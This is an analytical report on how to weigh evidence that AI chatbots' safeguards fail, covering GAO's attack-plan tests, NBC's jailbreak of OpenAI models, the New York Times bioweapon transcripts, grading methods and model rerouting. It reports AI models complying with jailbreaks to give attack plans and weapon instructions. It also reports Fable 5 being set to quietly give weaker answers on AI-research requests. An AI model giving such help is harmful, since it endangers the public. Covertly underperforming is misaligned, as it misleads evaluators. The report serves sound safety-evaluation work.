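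Anthropic's main defence was that it designs safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", and therefore uses several layers. That is a sensible design, but GAO's investigators still obtained a whole attack plan, so the layers active during the test did not prevent it. Later layers might still have stopped a real attacker, for example if staff had banned the account or called the police before anyone bought materials.

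GAO's results table combines refusals, removed information and suspended accounts in a single yes-or-no row, so readers can't tell which platforms suspended an investigator and which only refused some requests. A company that detected the investigators and suspended their account would have a much better case that its safeguards work than one that refused a few requests and let the same user continue.

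### What can four runs establish?

The GAO tests show that, in spring 2026, a determined person could get a detailed attack plan from each of the four platforms. They give only a rough idea of how likely another person would be to succeed. A single successful run is weak evidence of a high success rate, because a method that works only 5% of the time can also succeed on the first try.

Together, the four results suggest that people with the investigators' skill and patience would probably get a plan in about half of their attempts or more. If every platform had the same chance *p* of producing a plan, the probability of four successes in four runs would be *p*⁴, which is below 5% unless *p* is at least 47%. That figure is for a whole attempt, which could take up to 12 hours and perhaps hundreds of prompts, not for a single request. It also assumes that the platforms were equally easy to get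 past, which they may not have been. Walsh said that the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

The tests also don't show which platform is safest. GAO labelled the platforms A to D at random and did not publish which was which. Even if it had, a ranking would be unreliable, because GAO tested each platform on only one scenario. The two bomb plans had exact dates and the grid plans didn't, but this may reflect the kind of attack more than the quality of the safeguards. Random assignment prevented GAO from giving the easier scenario to a company it favoured, but with only two platforms per scenario, random assignment could not even out the differences between scenarios.

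GAO also reported only that each plan took less than 12 hours. A plan might have taken 11 hours on one platform and 20 minutes on another. Results reported this way would not show an improvement as large as the one AISI measured in biological safeguards. GAO added that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO withheld the prompts, the model details and much of the content to prevent misuse. Withholding the content was a reasonable precaution, but without the models' names, nobody outside GAO and the companies can look up what a developer had claimed about the version that failed or check whether a later version does better.

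Hassan said that a terrorist could use an AI platform and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO's investigators did this, but whether most would-be terrorists could do the same depends on how skilled the investigators were. The techniques were common, which suggests that many people could learn them. The evidence better supports Walsh's conclusion that these products "are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them.

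### Did GAO contradict anything the companies had promised?

GAO's results do not contradict a determination under OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework, because both leave out conventional bombs. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern attacks on computers, so they do not cover attacks on a substation with drones or guns, even if the economic damage is large. For the same reason, neither scenario seems to fit the kinds of conduct listed in California's Act.

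GAO's results bear more directly on usage policies, because they show that the companies enforce those policies imperfectly. The policies are rules for customers, so if one forbids asking for help with an attack, the investigators broke it, not the company.

Whether GAO's findings contradict a company's public statements depends on how strong those statements were. Lichtenberg notes that GAO's report cites a June statement by Anthropic that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks. GAO's result for Claude is what one would expect from that statement. Such a result would contradict a company's claim that its chatbot could not help a bomber, but none of the four replies to GAO made that claim.

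The stronger criticism is that the frameworks leave out conventional violence. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings, so such violence is a more immediate problem than a novice with a pathogen.

GAO made no recommendations, though it wrote in an earlier briefing that developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over dealing with malicious use. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans an early hearing on AI risks.

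### One jailbreak, five OpenAI models

In October 2025 NBC News published a test of five named OpenAI models, so readers can compare the results with OpenAI's earlier statements. Reporters used a single short jailbreak on the models and then asked questions that they should have refused. The reporters obtained hundreds of harmful answers, including instructions for explosives and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

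| Model | How people could use it | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | The main model in ChatGPT | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT switched to it after a user reached a message limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | An older model still available in ChatGPT | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Open-weight models that anyone could download | 243 of 250 (97%) |

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model, refused all 20 times. Its true answer rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence, but that is far below the other models' rates. NBC did not say how many prompts the 49% and 93% figures were based on. A rounded 49% requires at least 35 prompts, but 93% could come from as few as 14, so the exact figure for o4-mini may not be reliable. Even so, the difference from GPT-5 is too large for chance to explain easily.

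The result for GPT-5-mini matters most for ordinary users, because ChatGPT switched them to that model automatically when they reached their limit for GPT-5. The limit was 10 messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers. Readers could therefore mistake GPT-5's resistance to the jailbreak for that of ChatGPT as a whole, when for free users it covered only the first 10 messages in each five-hour period.

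NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them refused. This is only weak evidence that these models have stronger safeguards than OpenAI's. A jailbreak that works on one company's models may fail on another's for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the safeguards, and a different jailbreak might have reversed the result.

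### Do NBC's results contradict OpenAI?

OpenAI had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release. Strictly, that describes how thoroughly the company tested the model, and even its most rigorous program can miss a simple jailbreak. But many readers would have taken it to mean that the model was safe, which is very hard to reconcile with a 93% failure rate.

OpenAI had described safety as "foundational" to its approach to the open-weight models. It also said it had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the training data. NBC's 97% figure doesn't contradict the claim about filtering. Filtering is meant to reduce the hazardous information a model can provide, and a model with little information about pathogens may still answer questions about them.

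The quality of the answers is a better test of the training-data filtering. For NBC, Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work together. This is roughly what one would expect if the filtering had helped, but ten answers from one model are a small sample, and models trained on unfiltered data also produce muddled protocols.

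OpenAI's formal determination that its safeguards were adequate is harder to assess. It was relying on them because it treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk, and GPT-5 withstood the jailbreak. GPT-5-mini didn't, and NBC wrote that the four weaker models all agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests. However, NBC's questions ranged from weapons to bank fraud, and it published no separate rates for biology. It also did not say whether it had used the ChatGPT app or the programming interface. The published figures therefore do not establish that the models in the app often answered biological questions well enough to help a novice, which would have seriously challenged OpenAI's claim.

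OpenAI replied that asking for help causing mass harm violates its usage policies, that it may ban users who keep asking, and that it constantly refines its models. A ban is a safeguard against someone who needs answers over several weeks, but the reporters obtained hundreds of harmful answers, and NBC does not mention that any of them were banned.

NBC had sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August. When the article appeared in October, the jailbreak still seemed to work on several of the models, so NBC kept its wording secret. A report like this should have started the safeguard review that OpenAI promises in its framework. The company may have done the review and decided that the answers were not dangerous enough to need an urgent fix, but it neither confirmed nor ruled this out in its reply to NBC.

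### Changes that nobody has yet tested

OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026, two weeks after GAO sent its report to Hassan. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons, and a plan to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. OpenAI expected to start introducing the limits within a few weeks.

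GAO's spring results can't contradict that announcement, because the limits did not exist then. Outsiders could test the announced limits by sending the same requests before and after the change, along with reworded versions and some legitimate questions, such as those a historian might ask about weapons.

In the same post, OpenAI reported that it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The referrals at least show that its monitoring leads to action outside the chat, which neither GAO nor NBC set out to measure. To judge how well the monitoring works, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous users it missed.

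Some newsroom tests concern behaviour for which the companies may have no clear rule. On 1 October 2026 the *Guardian* reported that it had asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT and Grok did so on request, and Gemini did after being asked to make the woman look more "western", while Claude said that it would not make such an edit. Many people would find the edited pictures offensive, and the same edit to a photograph of a real woman could be used to harass her. But the woman in the picture did not exist, and edited images are another subject that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do not cover. The test showed that the companies' products behave differently, but not that any company had broken a promise.

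## When experts call an answer dangerous, how much does that show?

If an expert calls a chatbot's answer dangerous, the safeguards have probably let through something a specialist would have blocked. It is harder to judge whether the answer would help anyone carry out an attack, because that depends on who is asking, what they could find elsewhere and whether they could follow the instructions. Experts who agree about the biology can still disagree about these things. In 2026 two American newspapers reported expert judgements of this kind, and in one case the companies replied with judgements from their own experts.

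### The New York Times transcripts

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (29 April 2026) described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming. In another, Anthropic's Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. ChatGPT first refused to model how biological material would spread from a high altitude, saying this would be "too easy to repurpose for harm", but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city.

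Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The tool returned 8,000 words of instructions, which the scientist said were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said it planned an attack for him and answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Customers may never have used the version he tested, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, so outsiders can't compare his account with the developer's claims.

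The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine their plans. But the article doesn't report how many of the seven considered each transcript dangerous, or how many conversations the scientists held to get these transcripts.

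Some of those involved also had interests in the outcome. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Esvelt has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, and wants companies to share a wide range of biological information only with approved users. These interests may have influenced which transcripts readers heard about, though they don't make the transcripts less genuine.

### What did the two sides disagree about?

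All three companies said the chats did not give enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google relied on its own biology experts, who had judged that the answers were not harmful. In a longer statement quoted by the business magazine Inc. in *‘Deviousness and cunning’*, Google said that the information was public, that it lacked "actionable specificity" and that the model was no longer available in the Gemini app. Anthropic said the transcripts did not offer "actionable assistance". OpenAI said the high-altitude example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

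The companies mostly did not say that the biology was wrong. Their replies make four separate claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| The companies' reply | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The information is public | Give similar people a search engine and the same amount of time, and compare what they find |
| The answer is not actionable | Have specialists count the missing and incorrect steps |
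| It does not really increase anyone's ability | Run a trial that compares people with and without the model |
| The model is outdated | Repeat the same requests on the current one |

Pointing out that an answer contains only public information can be a poor defence even when it is true, because that information can take weeks to find and put together. Neither Google nor the newspaper reported testing how long this would take someone with a search engine.

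Part of the disagreement was about who the attacker would be. Kuhn said that experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus from scratch, but worried about experienced people using AI. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training. Kuhn and Palacios could therefore be right even if a developer correctly determined that its model was below those thresholds.

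Anthropic's higher threshold does cover experts. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the test is whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. A skilled biologist who wants advice on spreading a known pathogen seems to fall between Anthropic's two thresholds. The experts' comments are better evidence of this gap in the framework than of a wrong determination.

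Google said that the answers were harmless, but also that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one about the virus. These statements are in tension, though a company may reasonably block answers it considers harmless as a precaution. If Google's experts thought the virus instructions were harmless, it would help to know what they were comparing them with.

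Anthropic also relies on expert judgement, so it can't easily dismiss this kind of evidence. MCNAIR found that most of the company's case for placing Claude Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold rested on tests in which experts and non-experts probed the model and found its judgement, ideas or technical guidance lacking. Anthropic's testers probably worked more systematically than a newspaper could, but in both cases specialists judged how much a model's written answers would help.

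### Reviews of real conversations

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on ChatGPT conversations that, unlike Esvelt's, seem to have come from ordinary users. Starting in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people had asked the chatbot about poisons and biological weapons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate". Some of the instructions were simple enough for a high school student.

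These conversations avoid one weakness of Esvelt's, because no critic of AI wrote the requests to make a point. They also show that people ask for such things. But the phrase "deadly accurate" came from people familiar with the matter, not from the reviewers. Pearl's account doesn't give the number of conversations the reviewers read, the share they found accurate or the standard they used. If they found three of 200 accurate, the safeguards were working far better than if they found 150.

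OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons. An accurate answer about poisoning one person could get someone killed, but it would not meet a threshold defined by thousands of casualties. To judge whether the review is evidence against OpenAI's determinations, readers would need to know how many of the accurate answers were about biological weapons.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. If OpenAI already had expert reviews showing accurate help with biological weapons, lowering the rating would be hard to defend. But the article doesn't give OpenAI's reasons or say when the reviews took place.

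OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the *Journal* that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. Judging whether the danger is credible is a separate problem from judging the answer, because the same answer can help someone make a vaccine or a pathogen. A grader can assess what the answer makes possible but often can't tell what the user intended. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists whose work with its models could have helped to develop biological weapons, but that it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate.

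### How to grade an answer

Newspapers usually show an expert an alarming transcript and ask for their opinion. The expert knows that a chatbot wrote it and that the reporter finds it worrying, but has nothing to compare it with. A more reliable method starts before anyone reads the answers.

First, the testers write a rubric that lists what an answer must contain to earn each score and which mistakes would make it useless. They fix it in advance so that graders can't loosen the criteria after reading something frightening. Anthropic did this in a two-day planning trial it commissioned in 2025. Biodefence experts scored each plan for obtaining a biological weapon against a detailed rubric and counted its critical failures (Anthropic, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). Counting the failures separately matters because a plan with nine excellent steps and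 one fatal mistake can score highly and still fail.

Graders also shouldn't know where an answer came from. Anthropic hid the source when it had molecular biologists compare scientific hypotheses from its model Mythos with those of specialist models. The biologists preferred Mythos's about 80% of the time, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026). For dangerous answers, testers could mix the chatbot's text with textbook passages and with notes that someone made using only a search engine. If graders find the search notes equally worrying, the chatbot has added little.

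Testers should include decoys, some of them harmless answers and some wrong in ways that would ruin the attempt. Decoys show how often a grader reacts to the subject or the confident tone. Suppose a grader calls 35 of 100 real answers dangerous (35%), but also 6 of 20 decoys (30%). The grader can hardly tell the two apart, so the 35% is little evidence that the real answers are dangerous. Convincing but wrong answers are a realistic problem in biology, where models have written laboratory plans whose mistakes only a specialist would notice.

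Finally, graders should give separate scores for accuracy, completeness and added help. An encyclopedia article may be accurate, leave out most of what an attacker needs and add nothing to what they could already read. The 8,000-word virus protocol was apparently detailed but partly wrong, and nobody measured how much it added to what a search would find. With a single label of "dangerous", readers can't see these differences, and a company can answer a claim about accuracy with a claim about added help, as Google did when it said the information was public.

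Even a careful grader can only estimate how much extra help an answer gives. GAO's experts confirmed that parts of the attack plans would work, which is stronger evidence than an opinion about the text. Trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance are stronger still. Anthropic describes its own written trial as an imperfect stand-in for a real attack, which would also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

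### When two graders agree 70% of the time

A single expert may be unusually cautious or unusually relaxed, so a test needs at least two, who grade the same answers without consulting each other. Suppose two experts grade 100 answers:

| | Grader B: dangerous | Grader B: not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: dangerous** | 20 | 15 |
| **Grader A: not dangerous** | 15 | 50 |

The two graders agree on 70 of the 100 answers, and each calls 35 dangerous. If they labelled answers at random at that rate, they would still be expected to agree 54.5% of the time. Both would say "dangerous" 12.25% of the time (0.35 × 0.35) and both would say "not dangerous" 42.25% of the time (0.65 × 0.65).

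Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These graders got only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The disagreement would also let a critic and the developer correctly report very different figures from the same grades. Each expert called 35% of the answers dangerous, but both called the same 20% dangerous, and at least one called 50% dangerous. The critic could report 50% and the developer 20%. Testers should therefore decide in advance which figure to report and how to handle split decisions, such as by asking a third expert.

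Raw agreement can be even more misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose two graders review the same 100 answers. They agree that 1 is dangerous and 93 are harmless, and each calls 3 answers dangerous that the other calls harmless. They agree 94% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.22. Nearly all their agreement is about harmless answers, and they agree on only one of the seven answers that at least one of them called dangerous.

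Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two virologists who trained in the same laboratory might both overlook how hard a step is for a beginner. The experts in the *New York Times* article and those at Google might have agreed well within each group but reached opposite conclusions, if one group judged accuracy and the other judged added help.

### AI models as graders

Experts are expensive, and showing them dangerous material creates its own risks, so testers often use other AI models as graders. FAR.AI did this in May 2025 for answers about chemical weapons from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just released with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. FAR.AI had taken six hours to find what the blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, calls a simple universal jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) reported that the model had produced more than 15 pages of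 detailed instructions for a nerve agent, and suggested that Anthropic's protections might be insufficient.

An AI grader can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers without fatigue. But it may have learned the same mistakes as the model it is grading, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Agreement between two AI graders is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two chemists with different experience.

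AI graders also make mistakes, which matter most when successful attacks are rare. A grader that wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes and misses a quarter of the real successes is good enough to compare a weak model with a strong one. But if 20 of 1,000 responses were real successes, it would flag about 15 of them and about 20 of the 980 failures, so most flagged responses would be false alarms. Even a real success may only mean that the model complied with a detailed answer, which could be wrong.

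In a comment on *Claude 4 You*, someone writing as a member of Anthropic said that FAR.AI's attack was outside the scope of the company's strongest protections, which covered biological weapons but not chemical ones. This reply did not depend on the grading. The comment quoted Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the measures initially focused "exclusively on biological weapons". Another reader wondered whether Anthropic had added this wording after the jailbreaks, but found it in the earliest archived copies.

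That is a good answer to the claim that the biological safeguards had failed. It is a weaker answer to ordinary readers of the announcement, which also described the measures as limiting misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had also written that the measures were not meant to block single, commonly available facts, but 15 pages of instructions are much more than a single fact.

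Nobody had shown how much the pages would help. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a response to the dispute, pointed out that some information about making the chemical was already on Wikipedia and that there was no way to tell how useful Claude's version was. It proposed giving untrained people a model and a harmless task, such as making ibuprofen, and measuring how their success depended on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A commenter replied that Anthropic had run comparisons with and without its model for biology, but not for chemistry. The AI graders could not measure how much the pages would help, because they judged text without information about what a beginner would do with it.

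### Are jailbroken answers worse?

Developers had some reason to hope that a jailbroken model would give poor answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested this by making a model refuse ordinary questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking it. The "tax" is the share of the model's usual accuracy lost when the jailbreak works. If a model normally gets 80% of the questions right but only 60% after a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. The tax was very large for some attacks, so a test that counts only whether the model complied could greatly overstate the danger.

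Newer research suggests that this protection is disappearing. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its usual performance, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. The researchers recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make answers much worse. They work for Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite result.

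The questions were multiple-choice, though, and writing a complete protocol leaves more room for mistakes. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In an early experiment on a longer task in which the model acted as an agent, jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. So developers can no longer dismiss a jailbroken answer from a leading model as nonsense without checking it, and critics still need to check even a long answer before treating it as correct.

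### Evidence that nobody can publish

The more dangerous an answer is, the stronger the reasons for withholding it. The New York Times left out the name of Relman's pathogen and other details, and Esvelt considered some of his chats too dangerous to share. GAO withheld much of what its investigators obtained. These were responsible decisions, but they leave readers to judge the worst answers by an expert's description.

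Secrecy can weaken either side's case. The answers a newspaper can describe most fully may be among the least dangerous, and a company can then correctly say that those examples are not very harmful. OpenAI's reply about the spread of pollen does not address the chats Esvelt held back. But without seeing those chats, neither OpenAI nor anyone else can check Esvelt's statement that they were worse.

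Testers can publish a good deal without the dangerous text:

- the model, its version, the date and how the testers reached it
- the number of requests that they sent, including those that the model refused
- the rubric and the scores from each grader, with their level of agreement
- how the same graders scored the decoys and the results of a search engine
- the graders' qualifications and any payments from AI companies

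These details would have answered most of the open questions about the 2026 newspaper reports. Testers can usually publish rubrics and request counts without helping an attacker, though they may need to describe some items in general terms. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full transcripts, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Someone later given permission to read the transcripts could then confirm that they were the originals.

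Readers still need someone independent to look at the withheld material. Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, but showed them to METR and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A newspaper or university could similarly give its transcripts to a government institute or to a specialist who works for neither the tester nor the developer. The reviewer could then publish a verdict on whether the withheld answers were as accurate and complete as the tester said.

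Some withheld details can be published once the developer has fixed the problem. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reports that the organisation found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks. FAR.AI planned to share more about GPT-5 after a disclosure period. Waiting works for a jailbreak, which is of little use once the developer has blocked it. But instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the chatbot stops giving them, so an independent reviewer's assessment is probably the best evidence readers can get.

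## Was the model tested the one the claim was about?

A dangerous answer may have come from a different model than the one in the developer's claim, even if the transcript is genuine and experts are right about the danger. Companies sell several versions of a model under one name, apply different filters to them, and sometimes pass a request to another model. A tester who records only "ChatGPT" or "Claude Fable 5" may not know which model or version produced the result, or which filters were in place.

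### What one name can cover

| What varies | How it can mislead | How a tester can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: a name may start pointing to a newer version without notice | The model can look better or worse than the one in the claim | Request a dated version and save the identifier that comes back |
| Size: a "mini" model may answer in place of the main one | The main model looks less capable, and often less safe | Check which model answered, especially after reaching a message limit |
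| System prompt: standing instructions that an app adds to every conversation | The model can look more or less cautious than it is without them | Compare the app with the programming interface |
| Classifiers: one deployment surface may have them and another may not | With them, the model looks less capable; without them, the product looks less safe | Check whether each refusal came from the model or from a filter |
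| Special access: approved users may face fewer safeguards | The public product looks less safe | Repeat the requests from an ordinary account |
| Cloud copy: another company's service may get updates later | A weakness that the developer has fixed still seems open | Send the same requests to both services on the same day |
| Rerouting: a weaker model may answer flagged requests | The stronger model looks less capable, or gets the blame for the weaker one's answers | Search the logs for a switch |

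Smaller versions of a model can refuse far fewer dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused 73.4% of BioTIER's dangerous requests, while GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 refused just over 90%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. A jailbreak of a mini model, such as the one NBC News reported for GPT-5 mini, is therefore weak evidence about the main model.

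The same model can have different safeguards depending on which service provides it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company updated its biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. A tester who used one of those services before its update could have tested the old classifier under the same product name.

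How much the surface affects refusals depends on whether they come from the model or from the provider's filters. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on biological research tasks and found that most refusals came from the filters, before the agent had begun to reason. LatchBio, a biology software company, found an exception in Grok 4.6, whose refusals nearly all came from the model itself, whichever scaffold the testers used. Moving Grok to a surface without filters would therefore probably change its refusals much less than it would for most other models.

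### When a weaker model answers

Rerouting caused particular trouble for people testing Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, but the API returned a refusal unless the customer had chosen to send them to Opus.

Testers therefore had to decide whose answers to count. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 two ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus answering the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place.

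The first figure is a fair estimate of what a customer gets with rerouting on, and the second is a fair estimate of what Fable 5 will answer by itself. Neither measures how much science the underlying model knows. An outsider would have needed access to the restricted Claude Mythos 5 to check what the model could do in the blocked subjects.

In tests of safeguards, rerouting can make Fable 5 look worse than it is. After a switch, Anthropic's apps keep using Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. A tester who sends 20 requests in one conversation and triggers a classifier on the third will get the last 18 answers from Opus. A harmful answer among those 18 is a failure of the product, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5's classifiers missed anything. The classifiers also scan files, search results and saved memory, so material the tester never typed can cause a switch.

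The apps now announce each switch between models and label the answer with the model that wrote it. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, recorded switches in a log separate from the answer, so testers had to search for them.

Anthropic also planned a change that testers could not have seen in any log. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the system card, Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development. An outsider measuring how well the model could automate AI research, which is one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, could have got a low score without knowing why. After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic added a narrow set of these tasks to the requests that visibly switch to Opus. When a developer secretly weakens answers, outsiders can do little more than look for unexplained drops in performance between similar tasks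 or ask for access to a version without the safeguard.

### Did Pliny break Fable 5?

Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny published several screenshots and said that a method using multiple AI agents had produced useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's response that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

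Anthropic did not say which outputs came from elsewhere or what had produced them. One plausible explanation is that a classifier flagged questions about hacking and rerouted them to Opus, in which case screenshots of the answers would show Fable 5's safeguard working as intended. Another model among Pliny's agents could also have written some of the text. Complete logs naming the model behind each answer would probably have settled this, but the public had only screenshots and Anthropic's account of them.

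Anthropic also argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this works on nearly all language models and does not disable the separate classifiers. This is a good reply to a claim that Pliny had defeated the classifiers, but a weaker one to the claim of a jailbreak, because refusals are also a safeguard. In July, Anthropic named safety training as one of Fable 5's layers of protection, along with classifiers, access controls and monitoring. Someone who talks the model past a refusal has got through one of these layers, even if the others hold.

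A detailed answer from Fable 5 itself about building a cyberattack could show that Anthropic's classifiers had failed, but an answer about psychological manipulation could not, because Anthropic does not list that among the subjects they block. Anthropic said that a wider review of recent use had found no case of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, but outsiders can't check that review.

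Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its system prompts itself, so testers can compare the published instructions with the behaviour they see in the app.

### The same name, a few weeks later

Even results from testing the right model may soon be out of date. Marshall and colleagues reran BioTIER on four models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after their first runs, with the same prompts and grading. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that each model refused.

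| Model | First run | 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Grok refused far more than Gemini in the first runs, but by July it refused less than Gemini. Two testers working at these different times could have published opposite rankings that were both correct. Every prompt was run ten times, so chance is unlikely to explain such large changes.

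SecureBio wrote in its summary of the work that scores change "from one day to the next". That may be true, but the published comparison has only two dates for each model, so it can't show whether a change happened overnight or over several weeks. The summary also named GPT-5.5 Pro as the model whose score fell, but the paper reports that result for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested as a separate model.

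Gemini's improvement seems to have come mostly from a filter on the API, not from the model itself. None of its refusals came from such a filter in the first run, but almost all of them did in July. A tester who requested a dated snapshot would still have been affected by this change, because a snapshot fixes the model's parameters but not the filters around it. Testers therefore need to record the date as well as the version, and to save the code the API returns when it stops an answer.

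### A high score for a model nobody could download

Sometimes the developer's own figure is for a different version of the model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put the model second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

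Meta had entered a variant of Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena's rankings, not the model that people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, in which the variant tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The version Meta released ranked about 32nd once LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

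Meta's announcement, as quoted by Willison, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The low ranking therefore contradicts what most readers would have understood, but not the literal claim. An outsider could have noticed the problem by comparing the leaderboard identifier, which ended in "Experimental", with the name of the model available for download.

That case concerned how much people liked a chatbot's answers, but differences between the tested and released models can also affect safety claims. SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model, Pre-Release Checkpoint 2, on the Virology Capabilities Test. The model scored 52% and refused nothing. This is useful evidence about the model's knowledge, but it can't show what customers would get from the released version. The same limit applies to AISI's jailbreak of an earlier configuration of GPT-5.5.

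### How far behind is published research?

Academic papers often test a weaker model than readers have in mind. In an audit first published in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They then compared the best model in each paper with the most capable one available when that paper's researchers probably ran the test.

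They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

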